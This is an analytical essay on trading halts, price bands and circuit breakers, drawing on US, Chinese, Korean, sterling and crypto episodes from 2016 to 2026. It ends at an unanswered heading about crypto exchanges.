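Amendments 12 and 13, in force from November 2017, changed how trading reopens after a pause. Under the old rules, if the listing exchange had not reopened a share within ten minutes, other venues could resume trading with a band based on the last reference price before the pause. Now nobody may trade until the listing exchange has held its auction. If buyers and sellers do not match within the permitted price range, the exchange extends the auction and widens the range, repeatedly if necessary. In the earlier example, the fund could go from $80 to $100 in one longer auction.

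The exchanges told the SEC that since the change, prices had been stable after trading reopened, including during the volatility of February 2018. But they acknowledged that no event like 24 August had occurred in that time, so the change had not been tested under conditions that severe.

Amendment 18 removed the double-width bands in the first 15 minutes. The wider bands were meant to allow for a volatile open, but their sudden narrowing at 9:45 also caused pauses. A Tier 1 share that stayed at $37 with a reference price of $40 was inside its band at 9:44 and outside it a minute later. More than 21% of all limit states and pauses came in the five minutes after the narrowing. The amendment also ended the doubling before the close for Tier 2 shares above $3.

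NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* recommended longer halts to clear imbalances between buyers and sellers. The exchange also stopped accepting stop-loss orders.

### Faulty bands on 3 June 2024

All of these repairs depend on the bands being correct. On 3 June 2024, the Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), which oversees the data processor for NYSE-listed shares, sent out some faulty bands between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m. Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke (2024), in *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%*, reported that the exchange wrongly halted about 40 stocks.

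The oddest case was Berkshire Hathaway's Class A share, which had closed on the Friday at around $627,000. A news report, *Berkshire Hathaway resumes trade after NYSE glitch showed shares down 99.97%*, gives a low of $185.10 before the halt at 9:50. Even a 10% band around the recent price would have blocked any trade below about $565,000. Trading resumed at $648,000 at 11:35, more than an hour after the faulty bands had ended.

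In a statement published by The Stack, CTA said the fault may have been related to a new software release. To fix it, CTA switched to its backup data centre, which still ran the previous, working version, and then restored that version at the main site. Knight's staff had also tried going back to old code in 2012, but this made their problem worse because the old code contained the fault.

NYSE then cancelled all the Berkshire trades from the incident at or below $603,718.30, according to Warehouse Automation's *NYSE Software Error Causes 99% Plunge in Berkshire Hathaway Shares*. This voided the purchases of buyers who thought they had paid a few hundred dollars for a share worth more than $600,000.

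The faulty bands explain the halts better than they explain the trades. A wrong band might permit a sale at $185, but the seller should first have traded with every buyer willing to pay more. The broker Joe Saluzzi raised this objection that day in a post that Markets Media reproduced, and CTA's brief statement does not address it.

The incident also showed that when all venues use one band, a software fault in one processor affects every exchange that relies on it. Venues could reduce this risk with a crude check of their own, such as rejecting any band more than 50% away from the prices of the last few trades.

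### Do the bands reduce extreme moves?

The bands prohibit trades at absurd prices and so prevent most of them. In a 2015 assessment, the exchanges found that they had cancelled fewer trades since the bands began. This is a benefit because a trader who buys in a falling market needs to know that the purchase will stand.

It is harder to establish whether prices are steadier as a result. The SEC relied partly on a 2017 study by its economists Paul Hughes, John Ritter and Hao Zhang, which compared the bands with the single-share pauses that preceded them. The study found evidence that the bands reduced extreme short-lived price swings, but the result depended on the method. Because it compared one safeguard with another, it also could not show how much better either was than having none. Nearly every US share now has a band, so researchers have no obvious control group.

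The LULD Operating Committee concluded that its data for 2025 gave no reason to adjust the band widths. Pauses averaged 43 a day, and the total was 22.5% higher than in 2024. About 65% were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more, while the thousand or so large companies in Tier 1 had only about two pauses a week combined.

The committee's data do not fully explain the increase. Among Tier 2 company shares, average volatility fell by 1%, although the median rose by 11%. Counting pauses also can't show whether they helped. It would help to know how often paused shares reopened near their price before the sudden move, and how they compared with shares that came within a few cents of their band but did not pause.

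### Bands for overnight trading

Until December 2026, the bands applied only during the regular trading day, which ends at 4 p.m. *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (ABC News, 2026) reported that several exchanges would add a session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. starting on 6 December 2026, leaving the market closed for only an hour each weekday. Overnight trading on private venues made up 0.8% of US volume in the second quarter of 2026.

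The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary rules for these hours. The listing exchange calculates one band for the whole night from two prices, the official close and the last trade of standard size by 7:45 p.m. The band runs from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. If the $40 share rises to $44 after good results in the evening, its overnight band runs from $32.00 to $52.80. The share could then fall 27% from $44 without touching the band.

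The band must also extend at least $3 on either side for a share that closed at $1 or more, and $1 for one that closed below $1. The exchanges wanted to avoid bands only a few cents wide, but the minimum has a large effect on low-priced shares. The table assumes a Tier 1 share whose two reference prices are the same.

| Share price | Usual daytime band | Overnight band |
|---|---|---|
| $40.00 | $38.00 to $42.00 | $32.00 to $48.00 |
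| $10.00 | $9.50 to $10.50 | $7.00 to $13.00 |
| $5.00 | $4.75 to $5.25 | $2.00 to $8.00 |
| $2.50 | $2.00 to $3.00 | No floor, up to $5.50 |

A $5 share can therefore fall by 60% overnight without reaching its limit, and a share priced at $3 or less has no effective floor.

Reaching the band does not start an automatic pause either. Venues must prevent trades outside it, and the listing exchange may choose to halt the share for the rest of the session. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) explains that the exchanges expected too few orders at night for a reopening auction to work. That concern is reasonable after the repeated pauses of 24 August 2015, but without an automatic pause, a person has to decide whether to stop trading at an hour when few people are watching.

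The exchanges expect the bands to affect less than 0.1% of overnight volume. They based this estimate on trading at Blue Ocean, a private overnight venue, where about one security a day moved by 18% or more. Blue Ocean already rejects orders 20% away from its own reference price, so the data exclude those orders. The exchanges plan to replace the fixed bands with sliding ones by the end of 2027, possibly with narrower limits.

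## Halting a whole market: China in January 2016 and the United States in March 2020

Price bands apply to one share at a time. US exchanges rely on the market-wide circuit breaker when nearly all shares fall at once, and they redesigned it after the Flash Crash. Under the rules in force since April 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two halts can start until 3:25 p.m., whereas the old 10% halt applied only before 2:30 p.m.

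In January 2016, China introduced a rule for halting trading across the whole market, similar to the US rule, and withdrew it after four trading days. The US rule halted trading four times in ten days in March 2020, and the exchanges recommended keeping it unchanged.

### Four days in China

The CSI 300, an index covering about 70% of the Chinese stock market by value, fell 45% between June and August 2015. The regulator responded with a circuit breaker. If the index moved 5% in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market closed for the day (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*).

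On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index had reached 7%. On 7 January it reached 5% at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the open, and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors had roughly 13 minutes of trading that day. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January.

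The US had already tried a very similar design, with a similar result, on 27 October 1997.

| Rule | First halt | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 350 points (4.54% that day), 30 minutes | 550 points (about 7.2%), which closed the market because it came in the last hour |
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | 7%, rest of the day |
| US since 2013 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes, then 20%, rest of the day |

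In their 1998 filing, which Connault quotes, the exchanges called the 1997 halt "needless at best". The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the SEC staff's reasons. The Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that the market was running out of liquidity. The thresholds were also close together, and the second one closed the market, which may have added to the selling after the first halt. China's rule also had two thresholds close together, the second of which closed the market.

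### How the prospect of a halt can bring it on

Investors can't change their positions during a halt. If bad news arrives before trading resumes, someone who has borrowed to buy shares may be in serious trouble by the time the market reopens. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors anticipate this risk, and compares it with the same market without a circuit breaker.

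Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* explains how the prospect of a halt can make one more likely. Investors are less willing to hold shares through a halt, so the price when trading stops has to be low enough to attract buyers who will accept the risk. Other investors foresee that low price and try to sell before the market reaches it. Their selling pushes the price down towards the threshold, which gives everyone else more reason to sell.

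A much simpler calculation than theirs shows the effect. Let *V* be what a share index would be worth if there were no circuit breaker, *q* the chance of a halt before the close and *D* the discount that buyers demand for holding shares through one. The price is then

P = V − q × D

Suppose the index closed yesterday at 100, trading halts when the price reaches 93, and *D* is 0.50. At the moment of the halt *q* is 1, so the price reaches 93 when *V* is still 93.50. News that justified a fall of only 6.5% is enough to stop trading. If *V* follows a random walk with a standard deviation of 2 points over the rest of the day, the chance of a halt is

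q = 2 × N(−(V − 93.50) / 2)

where N is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Value without a breaker | Chance of reaching 93 if investors ignore the halt | Chance if they demand the discount | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.50 | 2% | 5% | 97.48 |
| 95.50 | 21% | 32% | 95.34 |
| 94.50 | 45% | 62% | 94.19 |
| 93.50 | 80% | 100% | 93.00 |

The price falls 7% more than the value does between the first two rows, and 19% more between the last two. Volatility therefore rises as the price nears the threshold, even though the news is no more dramatic. In an earlier version of the same paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) reach the corresponding result in their full model, where the breaker's presence alone raises the chance of reaching the trigger price.

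The discount should be larger when the coming halt would last until the next day rather than 15 minutes. If so, the rush to sell in China should have been strongest after the first halt, when the index was two percentage points from closing the market for the day. The index fell those two points in about six minutes on 4 January and about one minute on 7 January.

### The evidence from China

Bad news can make prices fall quickly, so the circuit breaker did not necessarily cause the two fast falls. Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. They compared the four days under the rule with the ten trading days before it, then tested whether trading changed as the index approached the 5% threshold.

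Two of the three measures showed no significant effect. The chance that the price of the main futures contract would fall in the next minute stayed at around 50% even close to the threshold, and ordinary volatility did not rise significantly. But sudden price jumps became more common. The contract jumped in 10 of 624 minutes under the rule, compared with 13 of 2,700 minutes before it, and the average jump was more than twice as large. For each percentage point that the index moved towards the threshold, the chance of a jump in a given minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points, a large increase relative to the average of 1.6%. Traders wanted to trade more before a halt, while the number of waiting orders barely changed.

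The researchers also studied a period when the rule was not in force but the index fell far enough to have triggered a halt. In that period, closeness to the 5% level had no significant effect on jumps. This comparison is the best evidence that the circuit breaker itself mattered. But it depends on ten jumps in four days, and the result was not significant for one of the three futures contracts tested. The researchers also excluded trading after each day's first halt, so their test omits the falls from 5% to 7%, where the effect should have been strongest.

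Buyers may also have hurried. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of Chinese shares that rose to their daily price ceilings during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the market-wide threshold. Buyers apparently feared that the market would close before they could get these shares. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility, in a market where individual investors do most of the trading.

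### Four halts in March 2020

The US halts came as investors reacted to the Covid pandemic and, on 9 March, to a collapse in the oil price. The MWCB Working Group recorded the halt times to the second. Percentages in the table are changes in the S&P 500 from the previous close.

| Date | Halt | Reopening auctions began | After reopening | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 9:49:13 | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell | −8.0% | −7.6% |
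| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9:50:44 | Recovered slightly, then fell | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 9:45:01 | Opened lower, recovered, then fell in the last 35 minutes | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt, but never reached the 13% threshold. On 16 March they came within a percentage point of it.

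The halt on 9 March came more than four minutes after the market had effectively passed the threshold. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, was already down 7% at about 9:10, in trading before the official open. But the index still used the previous close for shares that had not yet traded, so at 9:30:01 it was down only 3.6%. The same weakness had prevented a halt on 24 August 2015. Connault calculated that an index based on current prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01. After August 2015, S&P had started counting trades on any exchange, which shortened the delay but did not remove it.

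In the March 2020 halts, US stock exchanges automatically stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, but CME stopped futures trading by hand. CME did not subscribe to the data feed that carried the halt message, so its staff waited on a conference call for the New York Stock Exchange to announce the halt. They then stopped trading about a minute after the threshold had been crossed. Some 4,400 futures and options contracts traded on CME during these delays. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had reached the data feed after the halts began.

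During a halt, traders could still enter and cancel orders on the listing exchange. Since the exchange matched none of them, buyers could be offering more than sellers were asking. Just before one large fund reopened on 9 March, the highest buyer was offering $205 and the lowest seller was asking $187. An auction resolves this by finding one price, in this case around $193, at which about 25,000 shares could trade. Connault noticed large groups of orders disappearing at once when nothing else was happening in the market, which suggests that people were intervening, though he could not confirm it.

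### Did the halts calm the market?

In September 2020 the SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to study the four halts. They formed the MWCB Working Group with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. The group concluded in March 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute pause.

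The group compared the four days with January 2020, when markets were quiet, and with the other volatile days between 24 February and 1 May. It measured how far quotes moved from one second to the next, how many shares were on offer at the best prices, how large the opening and reopening auctions were, and how often single shares hit their price bands afterwards. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions together were on average about as large as a normal January opening, so the halts had not driven traders away. Quotes became steadier after trading resumed.

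These results are good evidence that the halt mechanism worked, but much weaker evidence that it calmed traders. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the open, and the group notes that the first 15 minutes of the day are often the most volatile, so quotes would probably have become steadier anyway. The group had no comparison with equally large falls that went uninterrupted, though there were few to find, since the S&P 500 had fallen 7% from the previous close on only 16 days since 1962.

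The summary also goes further than the data. The group concludes that volatility stabilised at levels similar to January's, but in the detailed results only funds returned to roughly those levels. Volatility in company shares settled at the level of the other volatile days that spring.

The exchanges and their advisers had an interest in finding that the system worked, because they run it and trade on it. But they also had a commercial reason to oppose halts, since exchanges and trading firms earn nothing while trading is stopped. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, also found that the March halts had been effective. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results, using a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices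 rose immediately after trading resumed, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares.

Others doubted that the halts were needed. James Angel, a finance academic, told IFLR's *PRIMER* that most of them were "totally unnecessary", because traders had been able to study the news overnight and halting a market that had just opened made no sense. Hui Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached the threshold. The working group's figures partly support him. In the five minutes from 12:50 p.m. on 18 March, shortly before that day's halt, the quantity of most kinds of securities on offer at the best prices was similar to January's, and only one S&P 500 share had hit its price band. The standard that SEC staff set after 1997 was that halts are for falls that threaten to exhaust liquidity, and the 18 March halt looks hard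 to justify by that standard.

An industry task force that preceded the working group considered starting the breaker at 9:45 or raising its threshold for the first 15 minutes. After 9 March, several members doubted that halts so early in the day were useful, but they changed their minds as traders became used to the halts. The task force kept the rule because it was simple and would still protect investors if bad news broke just as the market opened.

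### The magnet effect in US data

In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC suggested raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%, partly because selling in China seemed to have intensified near the limit. The MWCB Working Group rejected the change and found no evidence of such a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and that on the four halt days prices settled at levels unrelated to either threshold.

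This argument mostly misses the point, because the magnet effect concerns how prices behave on the way to a halt, and where they settle hours later is weak evidence of that. The 11 March example is relevant, but it is a single day. Three of the four halts also had almost no run-up to study. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold within about a second of the open. On 9 March, and probably on 12 March, it was catching up with prices that had already fallen. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, but an index can show that pattern as its stale prices update, even if nobody is rushing to sell. 18 March was the only day of the four when the market drifted down to the 7% threshold during normal trading.

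Because halts are so rare, Chen and colleagues studied how trading changed whenever the market moved closer to one. In E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, as the distance to the next threshold shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, large falls became more likely than large rises, and trading volume grew. Their model predicts all three changes. But markets tend to become more volatile when prices fall sharply, even without a circuit breaker, so it is difficult to know how much of the pattern the threshold caused.

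If the US threshold does pull prices down, the effect is probably weaker than in China. A 15-minute halt with the next threshold six percentage points away gives investors less reason to hurry than China's rule did. The US data do not rule out a small magnet effect.

### Futures limits and the yearly test

The March halts exposed a mismatch between the limits on futures and shares. CME did not allow E-mini futures to fall more than 5% overnight, while the stock market halted after a 7% fall. The futures hit their limit before the open on 9, 12 and 16 March, so traders could no longer use them to judge whether shares would open past the 7% threshold. The trading firm Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* reports that overnight prices of SPY and the E-mini were at times more than 2% apart, while total trading volume in these products fell by nearly 90%. Optiver profits from trading such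 products and wanted the futures to stay open, but the 5% limit did prevent them from showing the market's price.

CME raised the overnight limit to 7% in October 2020. It also began reopening futures ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before shares, so that the share auctions could use a current futures price.

The US system for halting the whole market can go unused for more than 20 years, so it needs testing. The central data processors send out simulated halt messages in four tests a year, and the stock exchanges and FINRA must take part in at least two. From 2018 the New York Stock Exchange also required designated member firms to join one test a year. The MWCB Working Group recommended that all US exchanges adopt this requirement. Each designated firm would have to confirm that it could receive, or had tried to receive, the messages that stop and restart trading, and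 that it could send orders as usual afterwards.

While preparing for a 2019 test, staff had found that the exchanges planned to reopen in different ways on the day after a 20% fall, and that one of the data processors would have failed to send out some closing prices on the day of the closure. The exchanges fixed both problems in March 2020, the month in which the index came closest to the higher thresholds. No market had ever used the 20% closure, so without a test, these faults would have stayed hidden until the first real one. But such a test checks only whether messages and orders arrive. Firms cannot rehearse what their programs, or the people in charge of them, will do when real money is at risk.

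### South Korea in 2026 and the choice of trigger

Chen advises that thresholds should depend on a market's normal volatility, Vereckey reports. South Korea shows how often a fixed threshold can halt a volatile market. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes after an 8% fall in the main index, the KOSPI. On 6 November 2026 it halted trading at 9:03 a.m., its tenth use of a circuit breaker that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

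South Korea also still has a sidecar, a rule the US dropped in 1999. When KOSPI 200 futures move 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading in that direction for five minutes. People can still enter orders by hand, and futures keep trading. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 sidecars on the KOSPI by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008.

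Critics quoted by Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, argue that investors hurry to trade before the suspension and that orders pile up while it lasts. On 28 and 29 July, sidecars took effect early in the day and prices kept falling until the exchange halted the whole market. This shows that a sidecar can fail to stop a fall, but not that it made the fall worse. Most of the year's sidecars did not lead to a full halt, but that is only weak evidence in their favour, since sidecars also apply when prices are rising.

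Hong Kong limits prices instead of halting trading. When an order in a major share would trade too far from the price five minutes earlier, the share can trade only within a fixed price band for the next five minutes. Investors have less reason to rush to sell, because they can still sell during that time if they find a buyer at a price within the band.

Another option is to change what triggers the halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level, and shows in a theoretical model that this weakens the magnet effect. Chen similarly wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading. CME's Stop Logic already worked somewhat like this in 2010. It paused trading when a chain of stop orders was about to empty the order book, which traders could not easily foresee. The pause lasted only five seconds, so traders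 would have gained little by selling early to avoid it.

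## Markets with no common halt: sterling in October 2016 and crypto in October 2025

A market-wide halt needs an authority that every venue must obey. Currency and cryptocurrency markets have no such authority, because traders can choose among venues in many countries and often deal with each other directly. When sterling crashed in October 2016 and crypto in October 2025, some venues in each market had their own automatic safeguards, which may have made things worse for traders elsewhere.

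### Why nobody can halt the currency market

Most currency trading takes place over the counter, meaning that two parties, such as a bank and its client, trade directly with each other. Schroeder, Allan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* that a currency can therefore trade at several prices at once, and that dealers have no duty to quote a price.

The main electronic order book for trading pounds against dollars in 2016 belonged to Thomson Reuters, but it handled only 5% to 10% of spot trading (trading for immediate delivery), according to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018). Sterling futures trade on CME in Chicago. Either venue can pause its own market, but neither can stop a bank in Tokyo from selling pounds to a bank in Sydney. The EU's MiFID II rules do not cover spot currency trading, as the FCA's *New data sheds light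 on sterling flash crash* (2018) notes.

When only one venue halts, trading may move to others. *The Random Walk of High Frequency Trading* (2014) argues that, before US rules aligned the two markets, a halt in Chicago's share-index futures alone could have shifted trading to the stock exchanges in New Jersey. But traders elsewhere may also stop. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) describes mornings when a main European stock exchange failed to open. Other venues were open, but their prices hardly moved because traders had no main price to work from.

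### Seven minutes past midnight

The main account of the sterling crash is *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by the Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The report found a "confluence of factors" rather than a single cause. The sequence below combines extracts from it in Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* with the order-book data that Noss and colleagues studied. All the data come from the Reuters platform.

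| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:06 to 00:07 | About £60 million of orders were waiting at the ten price levels nearest the market |
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | The pound fell from $1.2600 to $1.2494 as £252 million changed hands, mostly through aggressive selling |
| 00:07:14 | The gap between buying and selling prices began to widen |
| 00:07:17 | Buy orders almost disappeared |
| About 00:07:45 | Orders returned for a short time |
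| Shortly after 00:09 | Buy orders disappeared again |
| 00:09:30 | The order book began to refill |

The pound fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within ten minutes. The first part of the fall, to around $1.24, was orderly and lasted about 15 seconds. The New York Fed's *Anatomy of Flash Events* describes this as a long time, enough for many thousands of trades. Most of the fall came afterwards, when fewer participants were trading and volumes were lower.

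Sterling fell just after eight in the morning in Tokyo, a quiet time for trading the currency. The bank staff on duty had less experience trading it, lower risk limits and less knowledge of which algorithms suited the conditions. Some traders had to sell more pounds as the price fell to keep their options positions hedged, and stop-loss orders probably added to the selling. The BIS found no hard evidence of a typing error or market abuse, but did not rule out either.

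### The missing futures price

As sterling fell, an automatic safeguard paused trading in CME's sterling futures. Some spot market makers are thought to use the futures price as a guide for their own quotes. When that price stops updating, their programs cannot check whether their quotes are out of date, so the safest response is to stop quoting or to quote much worse prices. This leaves fewer orders in the spot market and makes the spot price a poorer guide for everyone else.

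The BIS report says that the futures pause and the shortage of orders on the Reuters platform "encouraged further withdrawal of liquidity by providers reliant on data from those venues". This claim is fairly direct, but it combines two events without estimating the effect of either. The committee's press release, *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), lists several causes of the crash but not the pause. Noss and colleagues, who worked at the Bank of England, wrote only that the pause "may" have reduced liquidity and that it was difficult to know how much weight to give it.

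The Bank's staff also tested whether the selling alone could explain the crash. From past trading, they estimated that the sell orders they could observe should have lowered the pound by between 1.03% and 2.87%. The actual fall in the first 15 seconds was 1.8%, within that range, but the full fall was more than three times the upper estimate. *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* (Noss, Pedace and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of this research, says that the difference "might support" the idea that the futures pause amplified the crash. This is weak support, since dealers could have withdrawn for other reasons. The Reuters data also omit at least 90% of spot trading, so the researchers may have missed heavy selling.

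Schroeder and colleagues had better data on the dealers, covering about 30,000 over-the-counter derivatives trades, mostly agreements to exchange pounds and dollars at a later date. Dealers' trading fell from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million. Trades between dealers fell from their normal 61% of the total to 2%, so dealers could hedge only 31% of their client trades. Hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms bought pounds in the dealers' place, but at less competitive prices.

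The researchers found that illiquidity in the spot market spread to derivatives and back, because dealers in each market took information from the other. The FCA estimates that this feedback made illiquidity in the spot market 12% worse. The study did not cover exchange-traded futures, so the figure does not measure the effect of CME's pause, but it supports the broader claim that dealers withdraw from one market when they lose a reliable price in another.

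The pause therefore probably drove away some buyers, but nobody has shown that it caused a large part of the fall. Pauses in a single market can also help. CME's five-second pause in 2010 may have sped up the recovery in share prices, and investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) reports that the exchange credited several ten-second pauses with limiting a later fall. CME was defending its own system, but it is plausible that pauses worked better in equity futures than in sterling. The E-mini was the leading market for its index, so pausing it interrupted much of the selling. Most sterling trading took place outside CME, so the pause there did little to stop the selling but removed a price that other traders used.

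### Would a common pause have saved the pound?

A pause on every venue would have avoided this problem. Dealers could have kept their orders in place without worrying about trades at old prices, and stop-loss orders could not have triggered one another. Even a few seconds might have helped programs adjust. Traders hedging options would still have needed to sell afterwards, though perhaps to more buyers.

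The trigger would have been hard to choose. The pound had also fallen by a record 10% on the night of the Brexit referendum in June 2016, according to The Independent. *Market Functioning* (Salmon, 2017), a speech by the Bank of England's head of markets, describes that fall as orderly, with exceptionally high trading volumes. Dealers had prepared by reducing their positions, adjusting their algorithms and deciding in advance how much risk to take. A halt at 7%, like the US rule for shares, would have stopped trading on both nights, although in June the market was working well and traders were reacting to important news. A trigger based on speed, such as a 5% fall within a minute, would probably have distinguished better between the two nights.

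No single authority could have imposed either rule. Central banks and regulators would have had to agree on one and apply it to banks' private trades as well as to the platforms. Some trades took place at $1.13, but Risk.net's *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion* reports that a group of banks agreed to treat $1.18 as the night's low. That choice helped determine which customers' stop-loss orders counted as triggered.

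The official response relied on the firms' own behaviour. The Markets Committee said that the FX Global Code, a new code of conduct for currency traders, took account of lessons about disruptive trading, the oversight of algorithms and how to determine the low point of a crash. The FCA mentioned that individual venues could adopt circuit breakers, but this would not solve the problem of one venue pausing when traders on other venues rely on it.

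Salmon saw no need for immediate action, but in *Keeping up with fast markets* (2017) he warned that a flash crash might coincide with a margin call (a demand for more collateral from traders who have made losses) and so force further sales. On crypto exchanges, the crash itself can trigger forced sales, because computers check traders' collateral continuously and start closing positions as soon as it runs low.

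### How a crypto exchange closes a position

Most crypto derivatives trading is in perpetual futures, which follow the price of a cryptocurrency but never expire. Traders put up only a small part of a position's value as collateral. In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to buy $10,000 of futures.

| Fall in price | Trader's loss | Collateral left | What follows |
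|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | $500 | The position stays open |
| 9% | $900 | $100 | The exchange starts to close it |
| 10% | $1,000 | $0 | The trader has nothing left |
| 12% | $1,200 | −$200 | Someone else must cover $200 |

The exchange closes the position at 9% to leave room for error. This works if it can sell before the price falls another percentage point. But when many traders reach their limits at once, the exchange's sales push the price down further and bring more traders to their limits.

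If the exchange can't sell in time, it covers the loss from an insurance fund or another backstop. Its last resort is auto-deleveraging, which makes profitable traders cover what remains. Suppose the price falls 12%, so another trader who bet $10,000 on a fall has gained $1,200, but the losing trader had only $1,000 to pay. The exchange can close both positions at the price where the loss was exactly $1,000. The winner gives up $200 of profit, and the exchange has no shortfall.

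Most exchanges decide whose positions to close first by multiplying each trader's profit by their leverage (the size of the position relative to the collateral). Chitra estimates that well over 95% of perpetual futures trading takes place on exchanges that use this ranking.

### The cascade of 10 October 2025

At about 20:50 UTC on Friday 10 October, President Trump threatened 100% tariffs on Chinese goods. Many traders had borrowed heavily to bet on rising prices. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that the annual cost of holding these bets had risen from around 10% to nearly 30% by 6 October. Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* reports that bitcoin fell about 10% that day and ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, about 13%. Many smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes.

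Exchanges closed $3.21 billion of positions in one minute at 21:15, according to CoinGecko, and more than $19 billion over the two days. The full amount was probably larger, because exchanges limit how many forced closures they report each second, as Proof of Talk explains. *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, treats $19 billion as a lower bound for this reason. Prices partly recovered that weekend, and bitcoin was near $115,000 on Monday, according to *Crypto markets rebound after $19 billion wipeout leaves traders reeling* (Weiss, 2025).

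On one exchange, Binance, the prices of three tokens that customers used as collateral also fell sharply. The best known, USDe, is meant to be worth one dollar. It fell to $0.67 on Binance but stayed within 0.3% of a dollar on the decentralised exchanges Curve and Uniswap, according to Seward & Kissel's *Gone in 60 Seconds*. The other two, which represent holdings of the cryptocurrencies ether and solana, fell to 20 and 13 cents on the dollar, according to Tsentsura's *Binance Under Siege?* (2025).

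An exchange that values collateral at its own faulty price can close the positions of traders who are still solvent. A trader with 10,000 USDe and a bitcoin position that needs $8,000 of collateral is safe when USDe trades at a dollar. If the price on the exchange falls to $0.67, the exchange values the collateral at only $6,700 and starts selling the bitcoin position. Arbitrageurs then buy the cheaper bitcoin there and sell it on other venues, which lowers the price on those venues too, even though USDe is still worth a dollar on them.

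This process may have deepened the crash, but the faulty price did not start it. In Galaxy's timeline, USDe began to slip on Binance after 21:20, several minutes after the $3.21 billion minute. The head of OKX, a rival exchange, blamed Binance's promotion of USDe for turning an ordinary correction into a catastrophe, but the timing suggests this is an exaggeration. Tsentsura also describes an unproved theory that somebody attacked Binance.

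### Closing the winners' positions

Several exchanges used auto-deleveraging that night. The best evidence comes from Hyperliquid, which publishes its trading records. It used the procedure more than 40 times and closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. According to Cointelegraph, Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, said the exchange had worked as designed, with no downtime and no bad debt.

Chitra's analysis suggests that the design took more from profitable traders than it needed to. He compared the profits that Hyperliquid took with the minimum needed to cover its losses, and estimated the excess at $45 million to $51.7 million. This corresponds to about $654 million of positions that could have stayed open. Yan's defence is compatible with this estimate, because an exchange that takes too much also avoids bad debt.

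The procedure also closed hedges. A market maker may own a cryptocurrency and hedge it with futures that gain when its price falls. During a crash the futures show a profit, so the exchange may close them. This leaves the market maker unhedged, as a kill switch can, and gives it good reason to sell the coins and stop quoting. Cryptonewz (2026) reports that exchanges did close market makers' profitable positions that night.

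Auto-deleveraging protected exchanges but removed hedges that market makers needed, much as CME's pause protected its sterling futures market but removed a price that dealers elsewhere used. The evidence for crypto is stronger in one respect, because Hyperliquid's records show which positions it closed. However, they do not show how far prices would have fallen if it had not closed the hedges.

### Could crypto exchanges stop together?

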